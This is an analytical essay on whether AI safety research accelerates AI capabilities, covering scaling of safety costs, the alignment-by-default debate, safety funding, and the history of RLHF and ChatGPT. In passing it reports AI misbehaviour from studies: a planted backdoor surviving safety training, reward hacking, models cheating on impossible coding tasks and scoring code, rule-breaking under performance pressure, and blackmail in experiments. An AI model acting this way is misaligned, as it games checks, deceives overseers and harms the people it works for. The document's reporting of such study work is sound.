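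Comparing models within one family removes some of the differences between companies. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances and found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm.

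*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested whether models under pressure to hit a performance target would break rules to do so. Larger models broke rules more often than smaller ones in one model family and less often in another. More ability can help a model find a way to game the target or see why it shouldn't, and which of these happens presumably depends on the training.

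That would also explain why refusal rates differed widely in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) among the models with the most knowledge of dangerous biology. Some Claude models refused 90 to 95 per cent of harmful requests, while several Qwen models refused fewer than 40 per cent. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, likewise concludes that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability substantially more than would be expected from general gains in capability.

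The cleanest way to isolate the effect of size is to give models of different sizes the same safety training. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, did this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The question was how much computing power it takes to bring a model up to a fixed standard of safety. If $N$ is the model's size, Canale describes the burden for each risk as

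$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha}.$$

Correcting false answers had an $\alpha$ of −0.05, so a model ten times larger needed about 11 per cent less computing power. Changing the risky dispositions that models stated had an $\alpha$ of 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much. The estimate for sycophancy was 0.89, which would mean nearly eight times as much, but it was too uncertain to classify.

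If a company's safety budget grows in proportion to the size of its models, an $\alpha$ below 1 means that safety takes up a shrinking share of that budget. Somebody still has to do the work, so even these results show safety getting relatively cheaper, not free. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. Safety training done without knowledge of the trigger failed to remove the backdoor at four of the five model sizes. The experiment used simple two-choice tests, and the burden rose faster among the larger models, so it would be rash to extrapolate the results to frontier models, and Canale does not do so.

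Greater capability can reduce a safety problem without eliminating it. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models exploited flaws in their reward less often, but the lowest rate, from a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward, was still 11.9 per cent.

The kind of failure may change too. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency, meaning that it fails differently on different attempts, and how much comes from erring consistently in the same direction. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more inconsistent their failures became, and in several settings larger models were less consistent than smaller ones. If this continues, we should expect failures that look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. That would lower the risk of AI takeover, but accidents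 can also be catastrophic.

### Alignment by default

Some people expect AI to turn out aligned without any breakthrough in alignment research. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth considered what would happen if deep learning kept improving with more data and computing power, and researchers used whatever worked. Wentworth thought AI might then learn human values well enough, but gave this about a 10 per cent chance.

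Five years later Adrià Garriga-Alonso was much more confident. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) argues that models learn what is good and bad from the text they first train on, and that a modest amount of further training pushes them towards the good. It also argues that models have become better at doing what developers intend as companies have applied more reinforcement learning, contrary to the old fear that training a model hard on an imperfect measure of success would give it goals nobody wanted.

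Garriga-Alonso's best argument in the post is that today's models are too weak to hide plans for a takeover when they reason in writing, and nobody has found such plans in their reasoning. This responds to the possible objection that the models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. Garriga-Alonso proposes using each aligned model to help align the next.

In *AI Alignment is the Default*, Decker draws a similar conclusion from the history of technology. Engineers test machines and patch the faults they find, and Decker expects the same to work for AI. He doubts that anyone can align a technology by theorising about it before it exists. As evidence, he cites discussions on LessWrong in the 2000s, where participants identified the basic problems but imagined a program written line by line, apparently without anticipating machine learning.

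Much of the debate in the comments on Garriga-Alonso's post was about whether current models are honest. One commenter had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and received invented ones, then asked for real ones and received more invented ones. The commenter complained that the quotations seemed designed to please. Someone else replied that this needn't involve deceit, since a model that makes up a weather report will naturally produce something that looks like a weather report. Garriga-Alonso tried the same request. The free version of ChatGPT immediately replied that it couldn't read the file. The paid version gave a short quotation from memory, then replied that it couldn't read the file when asked for a longer one. Garriga-Alonso thought this looked like a reliability problem, but called it "a bit of an update". Another commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on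 35 per cent of impossible programming tasks even when the prompt asked it to report the problem instead.

*No, alignment isn’t solved*, published by Transformer, points to experiments in which researchers try to produce misalignment in real models. If they succeed easily, we should expect more misalignment outside the laboratory. Sceptics answer that many of these experiments rely on strange situations and conflicting instructions. That criticism is fair for a chatbot with a person watching, but weaker for millions of AI agents working unsupervised on whatever they find on the internet, because they will often encounter strange situations.

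Hubinger agrees that current models are quite well aligned and expects the difficulty to come later. A commenter under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* replied that models start out benign, and that reinforcement learning selects for dangerous traits so weakly that there will probably never be enough of it to change that. The later experiment on o3 is evidence against that reply, because capabilities training alone made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about its grader. The 2026 break-ins also weaken the claim that following developers' intentions is basically solved, although the models involved weren't trying to take over anything.

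Even if the optimists are right, alignment by default may still require safety research. Garriga-Alonso still wants developers to do "all the obvious things for alignment", and one piece of evidence in the post is itself safety research, an experiment in which researchers trained a model against a lie detector and cut its lies from 25 to 5 per cent. Another commenter, who thought alignment by default about 40 per cent likely, defined the default as hundreds of very smart people working day and night on existing techniques. On that definition, alignment by default could still depend on the people whose work catubc wanted to stop.

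### Does safety research need the strongest models?

Capabilities may help safety less directly, by giving researchers better models to work with. Anthropic said in 2023 that a major reason it exists is that safety research has to be done on "frontier" systems. Altman wrote the same year that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives two reasons for this view: results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, and strong models could eventually do alignment research themselves. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) The paper then argues against the conclusion that people draw from this view. Critics suspect the argument is mainly an excuse for companies to build what they wanted to build anyway.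 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 2023 that capabilities were "running vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment.

A 2026 study tested the claim against 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how much each one's central result depended on frontier models, and could do so for 477 of them.

| Score | Meaning | Contributions | Share |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
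| 1 | Didn't need AI models at all | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Models behind the frontier were enough | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the main result | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | Needed a frontier model | 13 | 2.7% |

Using a frontier model wasn't enough to earn a 4. The research in which models blackmailed an employee tested some of the best models of 2025, but it got a 3 because DeepSeek-R1, which was behind the frontier, also resorted to blackmail in 79 per cent of trials. A paper on training OpenAI's o1 to reason about safety rules before answering got a 4 because no weaker model in the paper showed the central result.

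Influential work depended more on strong models. Among the 96 scored papers with the most citations per year, 47.9 per cent scored 3 and 7.3 per cent scored 4. Scores differed even more between subfields. All 43 contributions on theory and agent foundations scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5 per cent of those on interpretability, while 62.5 per cent of those on evaluations scored 3. Research on controlling and monitoring AI had the highest proportion of 4s, at 8.9 per cent, which makes sense because supervision can't be tested well on a model too weak to evade it.

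The 32.9 per cent figure is rough. When the person running the study labelled ten contributions by hand, the language model agreed on only five, though it was never off by more than one point. All the disagreements were about whether something was a 2 or a 3. The 2.7 per cent figure seems more reliable, since even when the model was given instructions that favoured frontier dependence, it put only 5 per cent of a sample in that class. The study also has broader limits. Citations are a poor measure of importance, and it couldn't include unpublished work inside AI companies, where research that needs the newest models seems most likely to be.

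A bigger problem is that the standard for being "behind the frontier" changes over time. DeepSeek-R1 was behind the frontier in 2025, but nothing like it existed in 2019, and nobody could have used that year's models to study blackmail by AI agents. The share of contributions scoring 1 or 2 was 88 per cent in the period up to 2022 but fell to 61 per cent in 2023, by which time capable chatbots had become available to researchers. So the study is good evidence that most safety researchers don't need the best model of the day, but much weaker evidence that they could have done the same work without the preceding years' progress in capabilities.

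### Faster progress leaves less time at each level

Even if stronger models make safety research much more productive, it doesn't follow that we should build them sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the models at each level of capability.

In symbols (not theirs), let $r(c)$ be how much safety progress researchers make per year when the best models have capability $c$, and let $v(c)$ be how fast capability is rising at that point. By the time models reach capability $C$, total safety progress is

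$$S(C) = \int_0^C \frac{r(c)}{v(c)}\,dc.$$

Doubling $v$ halves $S$, no matter how steeply $r$ rises with capability.

Suppose researchers make 10 units of safety progress a year with the first generation of models and 20 units a year with the second, and that the third generation will be dangerous. If each generation lasts a year, they have 30 units when the dangerous models arrive. If each lasts six months, they have only 15. The faster pace halves their preparation, but someone who compares the two worlds after one year may think speed is good for safety, because the fast world has 15 units by then and the slow one has 10. The fast world also has dangerous models by then, while the slow world has another year to prepare.

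The argument assumes that racing doesn't change how much safety research people do at each level of capability. If a race brought in enough money to more than double the number of safety researchers, it could lead to more safety research overall. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the opposite, because competitors have an incentive to put their people and AI systems to work on capabilities. They add that many risks from AI also require laws and institutions, which can't be sped up in the same way.

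They also argue that an evaluation that finds a model too dangerous to release is of little use to a company that feels it can't stop. Evaluations are among the kinds of safety research that gain most from stronger models, but a race to build those models would make it harder for companies to act on the results.

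## What do AI companies get from safety research that others pay for?

In *The case for stopping AI safety research*, catubc guessed that developers were getting millions to tens of millions of dollars of free work, and gave hackathons, small prizes and academic laboratories as examples. Outside funders now spend far more than that on AI safety. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

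The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of who gives money in the field, has rough figures for other funders too:

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
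| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |

With a few smaller funds, this comes to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the entries are guesses. For instance, the 2026 figure for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The 2025 figure for Coefficient is about $50 million higher than Coefficient's own, probably because the two figures cover different grants.

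Not all of this money pays for research that a company could use. Coefficient's recent grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control misaligned models. But they also include $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks how fast AI is progressing. This work is useful to the public but doesn't make models safer.

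Governments also fund safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year and has put more than £15 million into research grants. The 2025 Spending Review set aside £240 million for it, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and HM Treasury announced another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Universities' own contribution is harder to count because professors' salaries and students' stipends aren't labelled as safety spending.

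Some people work for prizes or for nothing. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to break a system meant to stop its model from helping with chemical weapons. It estimated that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on this, and it paid out $55,000 in prizes, or about $15 an hour on average. Most participants got nothing. This is close to what catubc described, except that the company organised the contest and paid the prizes itself.

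### How the results reach companies

Companies can use a published method in training without asking or paying anyone. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University published *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced a way to train a model directly on pairs of answers that people have compared. Developers who use it don't need the second model that RLHF usually requires to predict people's preferences. Meta used the method the following year to train Llama 3, and paid nothing for it. It is debatable whether the method counts as safety research, since it makes it cheaper to train a model towards any preference, including a preference for livelier prose.

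Outside evaluations are easier to classify. OpenAI gave METR about three weeks to test o3 before its release in April 2025, and summarized the results in the system card, the document in which a company describes a model's abilities and risks. METR found that the model cheated in one or two per cent of its attempts at tasks, for example by exploiting the code that scored its work. Donations provide most of METR's funding, and it doesn't charge AI companies for such tests, though it accepts free use of their models. Donors therefore paid for most of the expert evaluation that OpenAI received.

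Outsiders also find flaws that companies then fix. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body funded by taxpayers, found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. An attacker who combined them could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the holes within one business day.

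The British institute does the same kind of work on a larger scale. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's. This comparison can't separate the effect of the institute's testing from that of the companies' own work on safeguards. The institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

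The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so companies decide whether this testing happens. In September 2026, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. Because testing is voluntary, a company can accept it for free when it expects to benefit and refuse it when the results might be awkward. The arrangement is therefore better for the company than one would guess from the institute's budget alone.

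Finally, companies hire people whose training others paid for. Before joining Anthropic, Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which runs on donations, so Anthropic didn't pay for those years of research. Hiring such a researcher may be worth more to a company than most published results, because its competitors can read the same papers but can't all employ the same person.

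Donors are now trying to draw people away from AI companies. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for talent, and it thinks many staff at frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the AI Security Institute. The two companies paid for some of the experience that he now brings to a charity's grantee.

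### What companies give to outsiders

Companies also publish safety research, which their competitors can use for free. Anthropic, for example, found that training a model on advice about ethical dilemmas improves its behaviour more efficiently than training it on imitations of a test. Any developer with a similar problem can try the more efficient method first. Some joint research also depends on material that only a company has. Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, could measure reward-seeking at different stages of o3's training only because OpenAI supplied unfinished versions of the model.

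AI companies also fund safety research directly. The British institute runs The Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for independent research, backed by governments, foundations and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The fund awarded its first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gives the sum as $7.5 million in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, where it says that no single organisation can make AGI safe and that it wants to support ideas from outside the frontier laboratories. This gift is about as large as the lower end of catubc's guess.

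Free use of models is a much bigger contribution. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value, since the companies only have to run the models, and the laboratory will get used to the companies' products. The credits contribute to safety in Hendrycks and Mazeika's broad sense, but they don't pay for alignment research.

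The OpenAI Foundation is hard to place on either side. It is a non-profit organisation that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so the $250 million in the table comes from an outside charity whose wealth depends on the company's success. (That figure is itself an estimate, based on the foundation's plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes.)

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, used three companies' publications to try to estimate how much of their research effort goes to safety. Finke used a language model to estimate, from the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a title as safety if its safety probability rounded to one, then fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share had changed over time.

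The share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Much of Google DeepMind's work was on applications and experimental capabilities. Finke concluded that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally, unlike most people in the field. But the samples were small, and the 90 per cent confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

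Readers of the LessWrong version of Finke's study found bigger problems. One pointed out that the study hadn't covered the separate alignment site where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts, so Anthropic's safety share was probably too low. Another said that the leading companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, which makes every company's safety share look too high. If a company publishes all 20 of its safety projects but only 20 of its 80 capabilities projects, safety makes up half of its publications but only a fifth of its research. The same reader noted that Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. Finke says the study accurately measures something whose connection to the quantity of interest is doubtful, and this seems right. The study doesn't measure how the companies divide their money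 or their researchers' time.

### How much is it worth to them?

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. If catubc's tens of millions means $50 million, that equals about six and a half hours of Anthropic's revenue. All the philanthropic money in the bulletin for 2026, about $1.8 billion, equals less than ten days of revenue at the same rate. Revenue isn't profit, and AI companies spend enormous sums on computing, but it is hard to believe that a company this size depends on donors because it can't afford safety research.

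The cost of a result is also a poor guide to its value. Epoch's $68 million may save Anthropic almost nothing. But a small university team can find a training method that saves many companies time and computing power for years, and a single security hole can cost a company far more than the salary of the person who found it. Valuing the subsidy properly would require knowing what each company would have spent to get the same result, or lost without it, which depends on whether it would have done the work itself.

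In the discussion under catubc's post, Kwa doubted that most outside research made products much easier to use, and thought that effect was mostly limited to work inside companies that was aimed at usability. Kwa suggested that a critic pick two 2024 write-ups at random from MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, and argue that their effect on usability made them harmful overall. Kwa's opponent thought there were fundamental limits to how well anyone could control AGI, but generally agreed that people in such programmes could do much less harm than researchers who align OpenAI's models for release. If they are right, the safety research that helps sales most is largely research that companies already pay for.

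A company may still gain more from an independent test than from an identical test by its own staff, because customers and governments have more reason to believe the independent one. This benefit depends on the testers' independence, so people might trust the result less if the company paid the full cost.

### Safety research as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Published research fits this description well. When Google uses a published way of detecting dishonest answers, OpenAI can still use it.

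The usual problem with public goods is that too few people pay for them. Suppose a piece of research costs $C$, and its results are worth $b_i$ to company $i$ and $B$ to the rest of the public. The research is worth doing if

$$B + \sum_i b_i > C,$$

but company $i$ has a commercial reason to pay for it alone only if $b_i > C$. If the research costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of five companies, none of them will pay for it alone, even though they would gain $20 million between them. If it would also spare the public $100 million in damage from cyberattacks, a charity or government has a good reason to pay.

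The companies still get $20 million of value without paying, as catubc says. But the public gets its $100 million only if the companies use the results. A method for stopping a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent protects nobody until a developer adopts it. Governments see their own work this way. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, describes helping developers find vulnerabilities "and fix them before they are widely used."

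*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes a similar case. It argues that companies and countries compete over capabilities but often share an interest in managing risks, at least where the work doesn't touch sensitive intellectual property. It also says that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost." Some contributors work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Alibaba, which would benefit from the sharing, so the claim calls for some caution. Their involvement also suggests that people at rival companies can agree on it.

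But the consensus also partly supports catubc's side. It says that worries about reliability and security are leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, and that progress on both enables innovation as much as it safeguards against harm. This is close to Christiano's point about unreliability. Research on making agents reliable can be both a public good and a commercial subsidy, and a funder who cares about slowing AI down would have to weigh the two.

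Casper and Mindermann also worry that companies use too little of the available safety research. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. Charging companies for the research would probably have made things worse in those cases, since a company that neglects a free safeguard is unlikely to buy one.

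One reader of catubc's post drew the opposite conclusion from companies' free access to safety results, and wanted researchers to keep their findings from the companies. The reader thought that not publishing wouldn't be enough, because people can leave a safety laboratory and take what they know to a careless employer, and so proposed the kind of control that secret military projects have over their staff, including the threat of decades in prison. Secrecy could make sense for a discovery that mainly makes models more powerful, but hiding a safeguard that works only once developers install it would cut off the public benefit along with the subsidy to companies. Another reader suggested a milder rule, that researchers shouldn't assume publishing is good and should consider holding back work that advances a specific capability.

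## Did training on human feedback speed up AI?

RLHF, which began as safety research and was later used in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case for catubc's claim that safety research speeds AI up. The researchers published their experiments, and in 2023 Christiano argued publicly with one of his critics about whether the work had done harm.

### Learning from comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. Somebody first has to define the reward, which is easy for a video game with a score but hard for scrambling an egg. A program with a badly chosen reward may earn a lot of it without doing what anyone wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people judge the program's behaviour instead.

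A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the program trains on those predictions. These steps run at the same time, so people keep judging the program's latest behaviour.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number. If the numbers for clips A and B add up to $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

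$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}.$$

If two options have equal totals, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If one leads by a point, its predicted chance is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. It did less well on seven Atari games, even with 5,500 comparisons, but made progress on most of them. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, without anyone having to work out a formula for a good backflip.

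The experiments also produced an early case of a program gaming its reward model. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the program that played Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

Christiano saw this as groundwork. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a model's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the model to take actions they would rate highly. He expected the basic version to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted to work on remedies, such as giving the judges AI assistants. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too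 expensive to train on, so they had little interest in the problems that might follow.

The next step was to apply RLHF to language models, but a 2017 prototype wasn't promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, joined OpenAI that year, hoping to move from RLHF to debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. His team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

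### InstructGPT and its alignment tax

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had learned to continue text from the internet, so if a user typed a question, it might continue with more questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to train it to answer such questions.

They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. In the last stage, the model learned to maximise

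$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives that answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that it would have given it before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model, which limits how far training can exploit the reward model's mistakes. The size of the penalty depends on $\beta$.

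Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3 originally.

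Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. They wrote that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an early outside response to the paper, recommended it to "even purely capabilities focused folks".

But RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt, each on the test's own scale and rounded to whole numbers:

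| Test | GPT-3 | After imitating good answers | After RLHF | After RLHF with original training text mixed in |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79 | 74 | 76 | 82 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 70 | 66 | 52 | 70 |
| DROP (reasoning about numbers in a passage) | 35 | 36 | 28 | 33 |
| French to English translation | 40 | 35 | 27 | 37 |

This was an alignment tax of 18 points on SQuAD. The researchers removed most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original kind of training into the reinforcement learning, and raters liked the model just as much. They wanted the tax to be low because a high one would give developers a reason to use unaligned models. Lowering the tax is a sensible aim for safety research, but doing so also removed a reason for companies not to adopt RLHF.

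### More useful, or more capable?

Raters preferred the small InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, but it did much worse on the tests. It scored 56 on HellaSwag to GPT-3's 79, and 28 on translation to GPT-3's 40. The prompts raters judged were mostly requests to write something or suggest ideas. So RLHF had made the small model do what people asked on prompts like these, but hadn't given it the abilities of a model more than a hundred times its size.

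OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has a more direct comparison. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7 per cent before RLHF and 74.0 per cent after it. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability at exams came mainly from its original training on text.

Multiple-choice questions hide part of the difference, because a model only has to pick a letter. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tests written analysis of language and literature. Human graders gave DeepSeek V3 Base, which has had no training as an assistant, 2.7 per cent of the available marks, because its answers rarely contained the required analysis. The assistant version did far better, which matters to customers because an ability that a model almost never uses when asked is of little value to them. But we can't attribute the whole gap to RLHF, because the two versions had different prompts and length limits,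 and training an assistant now involves much more than RLHF.

The gains from this kind of training also continued after a model's release. By May 2024, the current version of GPT-4 had an Elo rating about 100 points above the original's, which corresponds to winning about 64 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month that most of this gain came from post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned from a large body of text. He said the improvements added up to "a pretty good effective compute increase". RLHF was only one part of post-training.

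This evidence suggests that RLHF, at least in the form OpenAI used in 2022, added little to models' knowledge or reasoning ability but made them much easier to use. If it sped AI up, it probably did so mainly by making AI more popular and bringing in money.

### Was ChatGPT popular because of RLHF?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) described a worldwide "gold rush" among companies and investors.

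Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave RLHF most of the credit because he thought it was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and he estimated that its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research.

But ChatGPT differed in other ways too. It was based on GPT-3.5, a stronger model than GPT-3, it had also trained on conversations, and anyone could use it for free on a website. Schulman told Heaven that its raw abilities on standard benchmarks weren't substantially different from those of OpenAI's earlier models, but that it was "more accessible and usable". Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that the company had offered the same basic models to software developers for almost a year and didn't know why ChatGPT had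 gone viral.

The timing of ChatGPT's release doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the website. OpenAI's earlier instruction-following models had caused no such excitement without the website, but the main ones on sale also lacked full reinforcement learning and had learned by imitating answers that people rated highly. OpenAI released a version trained with full reinforcement learning only days before ChatGPT.

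Christiano replied that supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good dialogues, would have had a very similar effect. ChatGPT was partly trained this way. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Technically, a site that explains software, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, before the reinforcement learning began. Ryan Lowe, who led the InstructGPT work, said on a podcast from the software company Arize that examples of good answers can change a model's behaviour drastically, while RLHF allows finer adjustments.

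About 73 per cent of the time, raters preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only on written examples, so the finer adjustments mattered to users. Schulman's answer to Patel also falls between the two positions. He thought an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, but not with a single round of training on human-written text. People would have had to edit the model's answers and retrain it several times, which he thought would have been difficult.

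Habryka also cited Bing's chatbot, which Microsoft launched in early 2023 and which became notorious for hostile replies. He argued that the chatbot showed what a product without RLHF would be like, and that it wasn't commercially viable, but he was relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had used supervised training instead of RLHF. Another commenter blamed poor training data, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Bing is therefore weak evidence about RLHF, although it shows that a chatbot's bad behaviour can matter more to a company than its average score.

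Christiano's alternative has another weakness as a defence of safety research. One of the supervised models he thought compared well with RLHF had learned from answers that human reviewers rated highly. This is still training on human feedback, and some people call it RLHF too. If the question is whether alignment research made ChatGPT possible, replacing one such technique with another doesn't change the answer much.

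Christiano's better argument is that ChatGPT had such an impact because language models had become much better than people realised, and that people would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and OpenAI released it in March 2023. If he is right, ChatGPT brought the excitement forward by less than four months. But GPT-4 needed further training too. Schulman recalled that its first instruction-following versions were sometimes amazing and sometimes "pretty unhinged", so without RLHF its release might have been later or less impressive.

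### From billions of dollars to weeks

Habryka based the $10 billion on a guess that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including what companies such as Google spent internally. He thought this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off. The variation due to products would then be $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8 to 20 per cent of that. This share seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product ever.

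Christiano had objected that if everything important in AI got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation. He later pointed out a flaw in this objection. When influences are independent, some push investment up and others push it down, so their variances add up but their sizes do not. A hundred independent influences of 10 billion dollars each would produce a typical swing, in billions, of only

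$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100.$$

Once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he was probably happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought money drawn in by ChatGPT was three to five times as likely to speed up AGI as other AI spending. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

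Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share of the speedup at least four to eight weeks. Christiano estimated that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These figures cover different things and are all guesses. Still, the two men disagreed much less than the argument about $10 billion suggests, and neither thought that RLHF had brought powerful AI forward by years.

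The estimates leave out some effects that are hard to express in weeks. Habryka also worried that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race. He thought Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing AGI companies and would make regulation harder. One reader replied that large companies sometimes welcome regulation because they can afford the costs more easily than smaller competitors.

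### Would someone else have done it?

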